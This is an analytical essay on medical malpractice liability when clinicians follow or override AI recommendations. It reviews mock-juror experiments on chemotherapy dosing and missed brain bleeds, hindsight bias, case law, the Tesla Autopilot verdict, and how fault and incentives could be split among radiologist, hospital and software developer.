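In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues based an experiment on the ovarian cancer case that Price and colleagues had imagined. In the scenario, a hospital routinely uses a system called Oncology-AI, which has the relevant regulatory approvals. The system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The physician either accepts the recommendation or rejects it and gives the other dose. This makes four versions, and in all of them the treatment harms the patient. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

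The researchers compared the ratings with four models of how people might judge the physician:

- **Follow the AI.** Accepting the recommendation protects the physician, whatever the dose.
- **Follow standard care.** Only the dose matters. This is what the table by Price and colleagues predicts.
- **Follow both.** Standard care and agreement with the AI each count in the physician's favour.
- **Discretion.** Neither makes much difference, because people defer to the physician's choice.

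Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment and published the results in September 2026. They surveyed US and German adults in 2023, and physicians at four German university hospitals in 2023 and 2024. The lay participants imagined themselves as jurors. The physicians imagined themselves as medical experts, because in Germany a court-appointed expert often decides whether there was a breach. The analysis covered 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

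| AI recommends | Physician | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepts | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard | Rejects | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Accepts | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard | Rejects | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

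The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint, since the scale ends at 7.

Both research teams concluded that "follow both" fits best. In the 2023 US sample, giving the standard dose added 0.29 points to a physician's rating, and agreeing with the AI added 0.42. A physician who accepts a standard recommendation therefore scores 0.71 points higher than one who rejects it. A physician who accepts a nonstandard recommendation gains 0.42 for agreeing with the AI but loses 0.29 for the unusual dose, leaving an advantage of 0.13, which is small enough to be chance.

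This explains why jurors seem indifferent to whether a physician accepts nonstandard advice. They do care what the AI recommended, but its support for a nonstandard dose roughly offsets their doubts about that dose. Tacconelli and colleagues call the two ratings statistically equivalent, meaning that any difference is probably smaller than half a standard deviation. In 2020 the difference was larger (5.09 against 4.55) and unlikely to be due to chance.

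Tobia and colleagues checked whether the average combined two groups, one that cared only about the AI and another that cared only about standard care. Ratings in each version clustered around a single peak, and 77% of participants rated the importance of both factors at or above the midpoint.

### What the AI's agreement is worth

Comparing physicians who gave the same dose is the fairest way to measure the AI's influence. The table shows how much higher people rated these physicians when the AI had recommended the dose they gave than when it had recommended the other one.

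| Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1.22 | +0.42 | +0.30 | +0.24 |
| Nonstandard | +1.22 | +0.42 | +0.07 | +0.76 |

Among US adults, the AI's agreement helped the physician equally whether the dose was standard (5.45 against 5.03) or nonstandard (5.16 against 4.74). Among German adults, it helped only when the dose was standard. Among German physicians, the gain was 0.76 for a nonstandard dose, which is unlikely to be chance, and 0.24 for a standard dose, which could easily be chance.

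These results are too thin to show that German medical experts treat AI as permission to depart from standard care while the German public does not. A difference as large as that between 0.24 and 0.76 would arise by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26), and only about 60 physicians saw each version of the case. The difference between the two German lay figures is also inconclusive (p = 0.09). There is clearer evidence that physicians were more lenient overall. Their ratings averaged 0.67 points above those of US adults, while German adults were slightly harsher than Americans, so the leniency probably comes from their profession rather than their country.

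The US results conflict with the table by Price and colleagues, in which only the care given and the injury matter. Jurors who read about the same dose and the same harm judged the physician differently depending on what the software had recommended. This may be reasonable, because the physician knew the recommendation when choosing the dose, and an approved system's support is some evidence that the dose was sensible. But a judge can end a case before trial if the physician indisputably gave standard care. A physician who rejected the 4,500 mg recommendation and gave 900 mg might therefore never face the jurors who would have rated that decision lower.

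The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The effect shrank by about two-thirds between the two US samples, although Tobia and colleagues had predicted that it would grow as AI became more common. The replication used a different survey company, and its question was about "other reasonably careful medical practitioners". Many participants would also have seen a chatbot make mistakes by 2023. Any of these could explain the drop. The newer data are about three years old, and far more people have used AI since, so the effect could have changed again.

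The study also gives no way to convert its ratings into cases won or lost. In the 2023 US sample, even the least popular decision scored 4.74, above the midpoint of the scale, and the 0.42-point difference is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

Another limitation of the design is that every patient came to harm, so advice the physician accepted had turned out badly, and participants could conclude that advice the physician rejected had been right. Tobia and colleagues point out that the two best-rated decisions were those in which the physician followed wrong advice. The experiment can't show whether participants were rewarding agreement with an AI or punishing a physician for ignoring advice that would have spared the patient.

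### A missed bleed, with and without AI

Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird of Brown University led a second series of experiments, in which participants gave something closer to a verdict. Unlike the chemotherapy experiments, these included a group who read about a radiologist working without AI. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) describes the first experiment, which Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025. Its 1,334 participants, all adults living in the United States, answered one question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?"

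About half of the participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and the others about one who missed a cancer in the chest. Each case had five versions. In one, participants also learned that 50% of the AI's positive findings were wrong (its false discovery rate), and in another, that 1% of its negative findings were wrong (its false omission rate). AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided against the radiologist.

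| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative findings are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its positive findings are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the bleed case, the share who sided against the radiologist was almost 17 percentage points higher when an AI had correctly flagged the bleed than when no AI was used. When the AI had also missed the bleed, it did not significantly protect the radiologist (p = 0.33). Bernstein calls the increase an "AI penalty" and, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, suggests that people tend to assume that AI gets everything right.

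Bernstein and colleagues found a penalty, but an older experiment found that a computer aid could protect doctors from blame. Pezzo (2006), in *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, asked 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates to judge doctors whose patients had done badly. Doctors who had agreed with a computer aid, or had followed it against their own opinion, received less blame than doctors who had used no aid. Doctors who had defied the aid were blamed about as much as those who had used none. Medical students judged the doctors less harshly than undergraduates did, much as the German physicians were more lenient than the public.

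Both studies found that a doctor fares better by following the software than by overriding it. They differ on how each choice compares with having no software, which matters to a radiologist deciding whether to switch it on. The software can only help in court if following it reduces blame and overriding it adds none, but it can only hurt if overriding it adds blame and following it doesn't reduce any. Pezzo's study involved much simpler software and was done almost twenty years earlier, so the newer result is probably a better guide to image-reading AI.

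### What jurors do with an error rate

Telling participants that half the AI's positive findings are false cut the share who sided against the radiologist from 72.9% to 48.8% in the bleed case. In the cancer case, the share fell from 78.7% to 73.1%, which is not a statistically significant difference. The researchers suggested that participants may have viewed the two diseases, or the severity of their consequences, differently. With around 130 people in each group, either effect could be several percentage points larger or smaller.

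A defence lawyer would want the jury to hear the 50% figure, but it is less favourable to the radiologist than the result implies, because it also means that half the flags are real. In the earlier worked example, that was too many to justify an override without a careful reading. It would be more useful for a juror to know how often a bleed is present when the AI flags the scan and a careful radiologist sees nothing, but the experiment gave no group this figure.

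It is also unclear why the error rates helped. The researchers' explanation, quoted by AuntMinnie, is that people who have just been reminded that AI makes random errors are more forgiving of a radiologist's errors too. The results also fit another explanation, that participants may have weighed the evidence sensibly. Dismissing an alarm is weaker evidence of carelessness if the system's alarms are often false, and agreeing with the system that a scan is clear is better evidence of care if it is rarely wrong about that.

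An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by telling participants that the AI's false discovery rate is 5%, meaning that 5% of its flags are wrong. If any reminder that the AI is imperfect makes people lenient, participants should still judge a radiologist who dismissed a flag slightly less harshly. If people are weighing the evidence, they should judge the radiologist more harshly, because the flag was almost certainly right.

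### One reading or two

Bernstein's group next kept the error the same and changed how the radiologist worked. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and makes a bleed worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

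In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then with it, and reached the same conclusion both times. Of the participants, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided against the radiologist after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0002).

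AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the share after two readings was close to the share in the earlier experiment when the radiologist had no AI. Reading first without the AI therefore seems to remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with it, although this compares separate experiments. AJMC adds that nobody yet knows whether two readings would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

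The radiologist who read twice spent more effort on the scan and formed an opinion before the software could influence it. The experiment doesn't show which of these impressed participants. Two readings with the AI's mark on the screen might have impressed them as much if they valued the effort, but not if they valued the independent opinion. This matters to a hospital because only an independent first reading guards against automation bias.

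The result shows that jurors look at more than the outcome. The scan, the AI's flag, the radiologist's conclusion and the patient's injury were identical in both versions, yet the verdicts differed by almost 22 points. Before they answered, participants read that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge "ordinarily used by radiologists under the circumstances". Many apparently took this to mean they should judge how the radiologist had worked.

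### How knowing the outcome affects the judgment

Even without AI, 56.3% of participants sided against the radiologist who missed the bleed. They had little evidence beyond the miss itself and the harm to the patient, and competent radiologists miss some bleeds. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened, could account for part of that majority. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes it from outcome bias, the assumption that someone who causes an accident must have been careless. Unlike a juror with hindsight bias, who thinks the radiologist should have seen the bleed, a juror with outcome bias may accept that it was hard to see and still blame the radiologist.

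Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight bias in a negligence case. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a recorded hearing or trial about a city with a new drawbridge. The city could pay an operator to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if the river threatened to flood. One group had to decide in advance whether to hire the operator, and three-quarters decided that a flood was too unlikely to justify paying for one. The others learned that the city had not hired anyone, that debris had caught under the bridge and that the flood had damaged a bakery. A majority of them found the city negligent. All the groups were supposed to apply the Hand formula to the same evidence, so without hindsight bias only about a quarter of these participants should have found the city liable.

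The judge also warned one of the trial groups about hindsight and asked them to consider other ways events could have turned out. Temple University's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that this made almost no difference, with 57.7% finding the city liable without the instruction and 56% with it. The groups had only about 25 people each, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but a routine warning from the judge does not eliminate hindsight bias.

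Professional judges show hindsight bias too. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes an experiment by Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016), in which 84 German judges read a criminal negligence case with or without its outcome. Judges who knew about the harm thought it more foreseeable and more often found negligence. Thinking more carefully does not necessarily help, because the bias comes partly from people's effort to explain what happened. They look for facts that led to the outcome and give little weight to facts that pointed the other way.

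Knowing the outcome also affects how medical experts judge a decision. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, a study at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners scored diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10, with 5 or less meaning insufficient. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which told the supervisor whether the patient did well or badly. The same decisions averaged 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one.

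Judgments of radiologists are especially prone to hindsight bias because the abnormality is still on the scan at trial, where someone can point to it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once jurors can see the abnormality, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. An AI flag probably makes this worse, because the jury sees only the flag that turned out to be right, while the radiologist saw it among many others, some of them false.

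The flag is still fair evidence, since the radiologist had it when making the decision. But hindsight makes it look more reliable than it was, so jurors give it too much weight. This is another reason to tell them how often such flags are false. The error rate in the bleed case may have worked by restoring some of the uncertainty the radiologist had faced.

Jurors probably judge both whether the conduct was reasonable and how it turned out. The workflow experiment is good evidence that they respond to what the radiologist did, and the drawbridge experiment is good evidence that they judge the same conduct more harshly after an accident. The AI experiments can't show how much the outcome contributed, because none of them included a patient who came through unharmed. Adding a version in which the radiologist dismisses the flag and the scan turns out to be clear would help to show this.

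Palo Alto University's summary also suggests giving expert witnesses only the information the defendant had at the time. In a case about an AI flag, a court could go further and send the expert a batch of flagged scans without identifying the one that led to the lawsuit. The expert's own misses would then show how hard the bleed was to see. This would not work in a highly publicised case, and the jury would still know what happened to the patient.

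### From a survey answer to a verdict

Of the 2,060 people who finished the survey in the 2020 chemotherapy experiment, Tobia and colleagues excluded the 693 who failed comprehension checks. The remaining groups were uneven, with 401 people judging a physician who accepted standard advice and 284 judging one who rejected nonstandard advice. If the groups started out about equal, people failed the checks more often in some versions than in others, and those who remained may no longer have been comparable. Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern of results when they included everyone, which eases this concern.

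The replication excluded even more people, dropping 48% of US adults, 41% of German adults and 36% of German physicians because they had not finished or had failed attention checks. A court cannot remove jurors for misunderstanding the facts, so the remaining participants may have followed the case more closely than a real jury would.

The written cases included no opposing experts. In a real trial, the patient's expert would say that any competent radiologist would have heeded the flag, and the defence expert would explain why the scan looked clear. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from an older study, *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008) sent jury-eligible adults a DVD of a filmed trial about a physician who had to decide whether to operate for suspected appendicitis. In some versions, the physician had used a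 points score based on the patient's symptoms.

Using the score did not affect whether jurors thought the physician had met the standard of care. They cared much more about whether the decision fitted the symptoms. But among jurors who found the physician at fault, those who saw the physician go against the score wanted a harsher punishment. An earlier conference abstract, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006), had reported that ignoring a score that indicated appendicitis also affected the verdict. That result is doubtful because the later article concluded that the aid did not change the likelihood of an adverse verdict.

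The DVD study suggests that the AI penalty might shrink when jurors consider a whole trial. But a points score is a simple sum that a juror could do on paper, and jurors who imagine that AI is almost infallible may find it harder to forgive a physician for ignoring AI than for ignoring a score.

Participants answered alone, but juries discuss a case and usually need unanimity or a large majority. Deliberation could magnify the differences between groups. If juries of twelve were drawn at random from a population in which 72.9% side with the patient, about 92% of them would begin with a majority for the patient. If the share were 48.8%, as among participants who knew the AI's error rate, only about 36% would. If the initial majority usually prevails, an expert who explains the error rate could affect verdicts even more than the survey answers suggest. Discussion could also narrow the differences,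 for example if one juror points out unprompted that AI makes mistakes.

The survey experiments are more useful for showing what raises or lowers blame than for predicting how often a radiologist would lose in court. *Doctors & Juries*, which reviews three decades of jury research, found that physicians win about half the cases that independent expert reviewers think they should lose, and nearly all those that reviewers think they should win. That is hard to reconcile with experiments in which more than half of participants side against a radiologist for a miss alone. The difference may arise because defence lawyers and their experts are, according to the same review, better than the other side at persuading juries to go against the reviewers' opinion.

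Most malpractice cases settle before reaching a jury. But lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind, so juror attitudes can still affect the size of a settlement.

### The incentive to agree with the AI

These experiments give physicians who worry about lawsuits a reason to agree with the AI. In the chemotherapy study, agreeing with the AI improved the physician's average rating in every group. In the bleed study, participants judged the radiologist much more harshly for overriding a correct flag than for missing a bleed that the AI had also missed. This pressure to agree comes from how people assign blame, since legal doctrine is more favorable to a careful override.

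The incentive to agree with the AI is strongest when it reports something the clinician doesn't see. If a radiologist overrides a correct flag, the patient may suffer a serious injury, and the flag becomes evidence. Going along with a false flag usually leads to an extra test, and few patients sue over an unnecessary night in hospital. Baird, in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". The extra follow-up causes patients discomfort and anxiety and raises health costs for everyone.

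The earlier Hand formula example illustrates the waste. In that example, further checking would catch a bleed in one in 200 of the flagged scans that the radiologist read as clear, and an overnight stay with a repeat scan cost $4,000. Ordering that stay for 200 such patients costs $800,000, and 199 of them spend a night in hospital unnecessarily. Reasonable care doesn't require this, but a radiologist who is afraid of being the one who dismissed the flag has an incentive to do it, because someone else pays.

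Deferring to the AI when its flag is false can cause serious injury as well as needless tests. In the workflow experiment, the patient had signs of a stroke, and doctors gave t-PA because the radiologist had ruled out a bleed. If the flag had been false and the radiologist had deferred to it, a patient whose stroke came from a clot might have gone without t-PA, which works best when given early. Jurors may find such an injury easier to forgive because the radiologist did what the AI advised.

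Radiologists may feel this pressure even when they have little trust in the software. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, found that only two trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. Only 12 found the rate of false alarms acceptable, and 22 said the time spent reviewing them outweighed the system's benefits. If those radiologists order more tests because of a flag, many will be doing it for legal protection.

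How often that happens is unknown, because the experiments tested jurors and not radiologists. Tacconelli and colleagues expect liability to influence physicians mostly through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers. A hospital rule requiring a repeat scan for every AI flag could generate thousands of unnecessary tests even if radiologists gave little thought to lawsuits.

Taken at face value, the same figures mean that having AI raises the average blame for a missed bleed if the AI flagged more than about 28% of the bleeds the radiologist missed. But a good system also prevents misses. If it prevented a quarter of them and flagged all the rest, the radiologist would still face slightly less total blame than without AI, assuming that patients were equally likely to sue over each miss. A radiologist who uses the flags to find more bleeds can therefore face less blame overall,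 even though each flagged miss draws more blame. One who runs the software but habitually ignores it faces the added blame without the reduction in misses.

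## Dividing responsibility among clinician, hospital and developer

The mock jurors who read about the missed brain bleed could find only the radiologist at fault, because the researchers asked about no one else. A real patient could also sue the hospital that bought the software and the company that developed it. If all three contributed to the injury, a court has to decide what each one owes. US law has no special rule for dividing liability when AI is involved, so courts rely on doctrines they developed for employees, drugs and machines.

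### Claims against the hospital

Under vicarious liability, a hospital that employs a radiologist must pay for the radiologist's negligence, even if nobody else at the hospital did anything wrong. This liability depends on the employee's fault, so a patient whose radiologist was careful gets nothing through it. Many US physicians are independent contractors, and a hospital may then escape vicarious liability unless it led the patient to think the physician was its employee.

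The hospital can also be negligent in its own right. Hashimoto and colleagues write that it could be at fault for using an unreliable system, failing to install updates, or keeping a system in use after it starts to perform badly. In one of their examples, an AI tool's accuracy declines over time and the hospital has no audit that would reveal this before a patient is injured. A clinician who followed that tool may have been careful, so a claim against the hospital matters most when the claim against the clinician is weak.

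An ordinary negligence claim against a hospital can be easier to bring than a malpractice claim. Many states cap damages in malpractice suits or require an expert's statement at the outset, and an ordinary negligence claim may avoid both. Mello and Guha describe *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which the plaintiffs alleged that the hospital had caused harm by not updating the software on a surgical microscope. They could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice because the software was managing administrative functions.

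### Claims against the developer

A patient can sue the developer for negligence, for example for testing the software on too few kinds of patient, or under product liability, where a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. The defect may be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings.

Product liability law is hard to apply to software. Courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product because it is intangible. Mello and Guha found that patients must show how and why a program's error occurred, not just that it occurred, which is hard when nobody can trace how a model reached its output. Most states also require proof that a reasonable, safer design existed and that the injury was foreseeable.

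Claims about warnings face a further obstacle, the learned intermediary rule. Courts developed it for prescription drugs. Under the rule, a manufacturer that adequately warns the physician does not have to warn the patient, because the physician chooses the drug and knows the patient. If the rule applied to the bleed-detection software, the developer could use it as a defence only if it had told radiologists that the software performed poorly on blurred scans.

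The analogy with drugs is loose, because a hospital usually chooses the software and the radiologist has to use it. The rule also gives developers a reason to list every conceivable limitation, much as fear of lawsuits led vendors of drug alerts to warn too often. The rule protects developers much less against claims that the design was defective.

Federal preemption can end a claim against the developer. Congress barred states from imposing medical device requirements that differ from the FDA's, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the US Supreme Court held that this blocks most injury claims over devices that have passed premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a device that the FDA had cleared as substantially equivalent to an existing one. Most AI imaging software reaches the market through clearance, so preemption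 probably would not protect the developer of the bleed detector. Where preemption does apply, only the clinician and the hospital remain as defendants.

### What courts have decided

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, inside and outside health care. The medical cases fell into three groups.

Some cases concerned software that manages care or resources. The best-known is *Lowe v. Cerner*, in which the court upheld a claim that a drug-management program had a defective interface. According to Mello and Guha, the interface led physicians to believe they had placed an order when they had not. The case is useful for overseers because the physicians made the right decision without following or overriding a recommendation, but the program's design kept their decision from being carried out.

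In other cases, such as *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a clinician had consulted software about a diagnosis or treatment. Courts disagreed about claims against the developers, and some allowed negligence claims to proceed. In a case outside medicine, a court dismissed design claims, reasoning that algorithms are not products and that liability might violate the right to free speech.

The remaining cases involved software inside devices such as surgical robots and implants. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, someone made a mistake while reprogramming an infusion pump, and the patient received a lethal dose of morphine. The lawsuit named the physicians, a technician and the clinic.

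These decisions are weak evidence of how courts will treat modern AI, since few of them involved it. Mello and Guha found that courts do not seem to distinguish AI from traditional software. A ruling about a badly designed software menu could therefore affect a later case about a neural network, even though plaintiffs usually cannot identify the fault in a network as they can in a menu.

*AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* (Black, Iliadis, Colton and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's overview, finds little case law on apportioning liability and no clear framework for claims against AI developers. Outside medicine, a federal judge in Florida in May 2025 allowed product liability claims over the chatbot service Character.AI to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. A patient could use similar reasoning against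 the maker of a diagnostic program, but the ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts.

### Splitting the damages

Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault. Suppose a patient's damages are $1 million and the jury assigns 50% to the radiologist, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the developer. If the radiologist is the hospital's employee, the hospital owes $800,000, which is its own share plus the radiologist's.

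Whether the patient gets the other $200,000 may depend on the state. Some states make each party liable only for its own share, so if the developer is bankrupt, the patient loses that money. Others apply joint and several liability, under which the patient can collect the full $1 million from the hospital, leaving the hospital to pursue the developer. English and German law generally take the second approach, and many American states use a mixture of the two.

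Juries get little guidance on what percentage of responsibility to assign each party. Under the American Law Institute's restatement on apportionment, they should consider the nature of each party's conduct, including its awareness of the risk, and how strongly that conduct contributed to the harm. A developer that knew its software failed on blurred scans and said nothing should therefore get a larger share than one that had no way of knowing, but the patient's lawyer first has to find out what the developer knew.

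Contracts can then move the cost through indemnity clauses, in which one party promises to cover another's liability. Mello and Guha recommend that developers agree to pay for errors in the model's output and hospitals for errors caused by poor deployment or misuse. They thought hospitals could get such terms in 2024 because many developers were competing for their business and data. Hashimoto and colleagues note that companies also use indemnity clauses and disclaimers to protect themselves, so a hospital with less bargaining power may end up covering the developer's liability.

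Such a clause normally affects only who ultimately pays, not the patient's own claim. Contract terms can still affect whether there is a claim, as when HeartWise's licence left decisions about care to the clinic. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would void contracts that require others to indemnify a developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models).

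### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-documented American example of a jury dividing fault between a person and an automated system they were supervising involves a car crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. According to Fintool, McGee testified that he had believed the system would brake for an obstacle.

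McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, CBT News reports, so the trial was about Tesla. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. Carscoops quotes Tesla's argument that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, leaving 67% for McGee, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reported. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the awards against Tesla as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit was pending that summer. In July, according to the U.S.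 Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, a coalition of business groups urged the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that it would impose a duty to adopt non-standard safety features and that the punitive award was excessive.

The percentages applied only to compensation. Florida generally limits each defendant to its own share, so Tesla's $42.6 million implies that the jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million. The punitive award was almost five times Tesla's share of the compensation, and the jury did not divide it with McGee, so a company can owe by far the most even when it bears the smaller share of fault. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) notes that the jurors had instructions to consider Tesla's knowledge of the danger, the degree of its misconduct and its finances.

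Unlike McGee, radiologists have years of training for the task they supervise. Studying a flagged scan and disagreeing with the AI is also very different from failing to watch the road. The verdict is one jury's decision, and the appeals court could overturn it. Still, it shows that jurors can blame an inattentive overseer heavily and also hold the system's developer responsible.

### The moral crumple zone

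The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often direct too much blame at the human nearest to an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Their mistakes afterwards received more attention than the automation that had left them so little practice.

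Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that buys a system for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The system performs better than the clinic's physicians, so the clinic tells them to stop doing full assessments and only approve or question the system's suggestions. Because approving takes less time, the clinic also gives them more patients. They soon accept nearly every suggestion. When the system makes a mistake, the physician's name is on the decision, and the physician may be held liable for the results of a workflow that the clinic designed. Giorgetti and colleagues call a person in this position a "liability sponge", a term they borrow from Elish and Hwang.

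They also argue that decision support is a decision-maker alongside the physician, so it would be unreasonable to place the whole burden on the physician. That is a weak basis for dividing liability, because software has no money and cannot take more care next time. Any share assigned to it has to fall on a person or organisation. The sepsis example supports a better argument, that the clinic and the developer made their own decisions and should be liable for them.

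Hashimoto and colleagues cite interview studies in which surgeons generally accept that a clinician who keeps the final say should keep the responsibility, and see themselves as "captain of the ship". Hashimoto and colleagues add that courts have been reluctant to let physicians blame a tool. There are good reasons for this view. The clinician is the only one of the three who meets the patient, and can stop a mistake that the developer could not have foreseen. If clinicians could pass the blame to the software, some would check it less carefully. Patients are also entitled to an explanation from someone who knows their case.

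In the middle of the twentieth century, some American courts used a "captain of the ship" doctrine to hold surgeons liable for nurses' mistakes in the operating room. They did so partly because charitable hospitals were immune from lawsuits, so an injured patient could sue only the surgeon. As that immunity disappeared, patients could sue the hospital too, and many courts abandoned the doctrine even though the surgeon's authority over the room had not changed.

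A clinician with the final say controls what happens to each patient, but not how often the software errs, whether the developer disclosed the software's weak points, or how many cases the hospital schedules in an hour. The surgeons' view therefore justifies holding clinicians responsible for how carefully they decided, but not for every wrong decision.

### A $100 fix and $1,000 of checking

The rule that decides who pays for an injury also affects who tries to prevent the next one. In a hypothetical example, bleed-detection software tends to miss bleeds when the patient moved during the scan. It leaves those scans unmarked, and radiologists assume the scans are clear. These misses cause an average of $10,000 of harm per 1,000 scans.

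The developer could make the software label blurred scans "not assessed", which would cost $100 per 1,000 scans and prevent 60% of the harm. The radiologists could instead spend about ten more seconds on every scan. At the earlier rate of $6 a minute, that would cost about $1,000 per 1,000 scans and prevent 20% of whatever harm remains.

| Precaution | Cost | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
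| Neither | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Extra checking | $1,000 | $8,000 | $9,000 |
| Design fix | $100 | $4,000 | $4,100 |
| Both | $1,100 | $3,200 | $4,300 |

The best outcome is for the developer to make the fix and the radiologist to do no extra checking. What counts as reasonable care by the radiologist therefore depends on the developer's decision. If the developer doesn't make the fix, the extra checking is worth its cost, and a radiologist who skips it is negligent under the Hand formula. If the developer does, the checking prevents only $800 of harm, which is less than it costs, so the formula no longer requires it.

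Suppose that whoever is liable pays for all the remaining harm, whether or not anyone was careless.

If the radiologist, as overseer, is liable, checking reduces that liability by $2,000 for $1,000 of effort, so the radiologist checks. The radiologist can't rewrite the software and has no contract with the developer, and the total cost is $9,000. Even this result assumes that the hospital allows the extra ten seconds needed to check.

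If the hospital is liable for the harm, it can demand the fix from the developer or switch to a competitor that offers it. The fix is worth up to $5,000 to the hospital and costs the developer $100, so they should be able to agree on a price. But if the hospital doesn't know that blurred scans are the problem, it pays for more checking instead, and the total cost is again $9,000.

**The developer pays.** The developer makes the fix because spending $100 saves it $6,000. But the radiologist now has no financial reason to take even cheap precautions, such as the $30 second look that prevented $2,500 of harm in the earlier example. Professional pride and the threat of losing a licence would still give the radiologist some reason to be careful.

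When liability is divided according to control, each party pays a share that reflects what it could have prevented. A fairly small share is enough to make the developer act. If it pays more than one-sixtieth of the harm (about 1.7%), the fix saves it more than $100. Likewise, a radiologist who bears 2% of the harm has $50 at stake when deciding whether to take a $30 second look. When precautions are cheap, making sure every party bears some share matters much more than getting the jury's percentages exactly right.

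Sharing liability can, however, discourage expensive precautions. If the fix cost $3,000 and prevented $6,000 of harm, a developer that bore a third of the harm would save only $2,000 by making it, so it would leave the software unchanged. A court can avoid this by asking whether each party skipped a worthwhile precaution and holding it liable for all the harm that precaution would have prevented. The developer would then be liable for the full $6,000. But the court has to know what the fix would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented, and the developer has most of that information.

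These calculations also assume that injured patients sue and win, which few do. Suppose the developer's share of damages is 30%, but only one in 20 injured patients collects from it. The $100 fix then saves the developer $90, so it has no financial reason to make the fix. Every obstacle to proving a software defect therefore leaves some patients uncompensated and weakens the incentive to make software safer.

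### Who should pay

A liability rule should take into account who can prevent the error with little effort or expense, who can insure against the harm, who knows how often the system is wrong, and whether injured patients receive compensation.

| Who pays | What they can improve | Insurance | Knowledge of error rates | Payment to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Individual decisions | Malpractice cover, with limits | Own cases only | Often limited by the policy |
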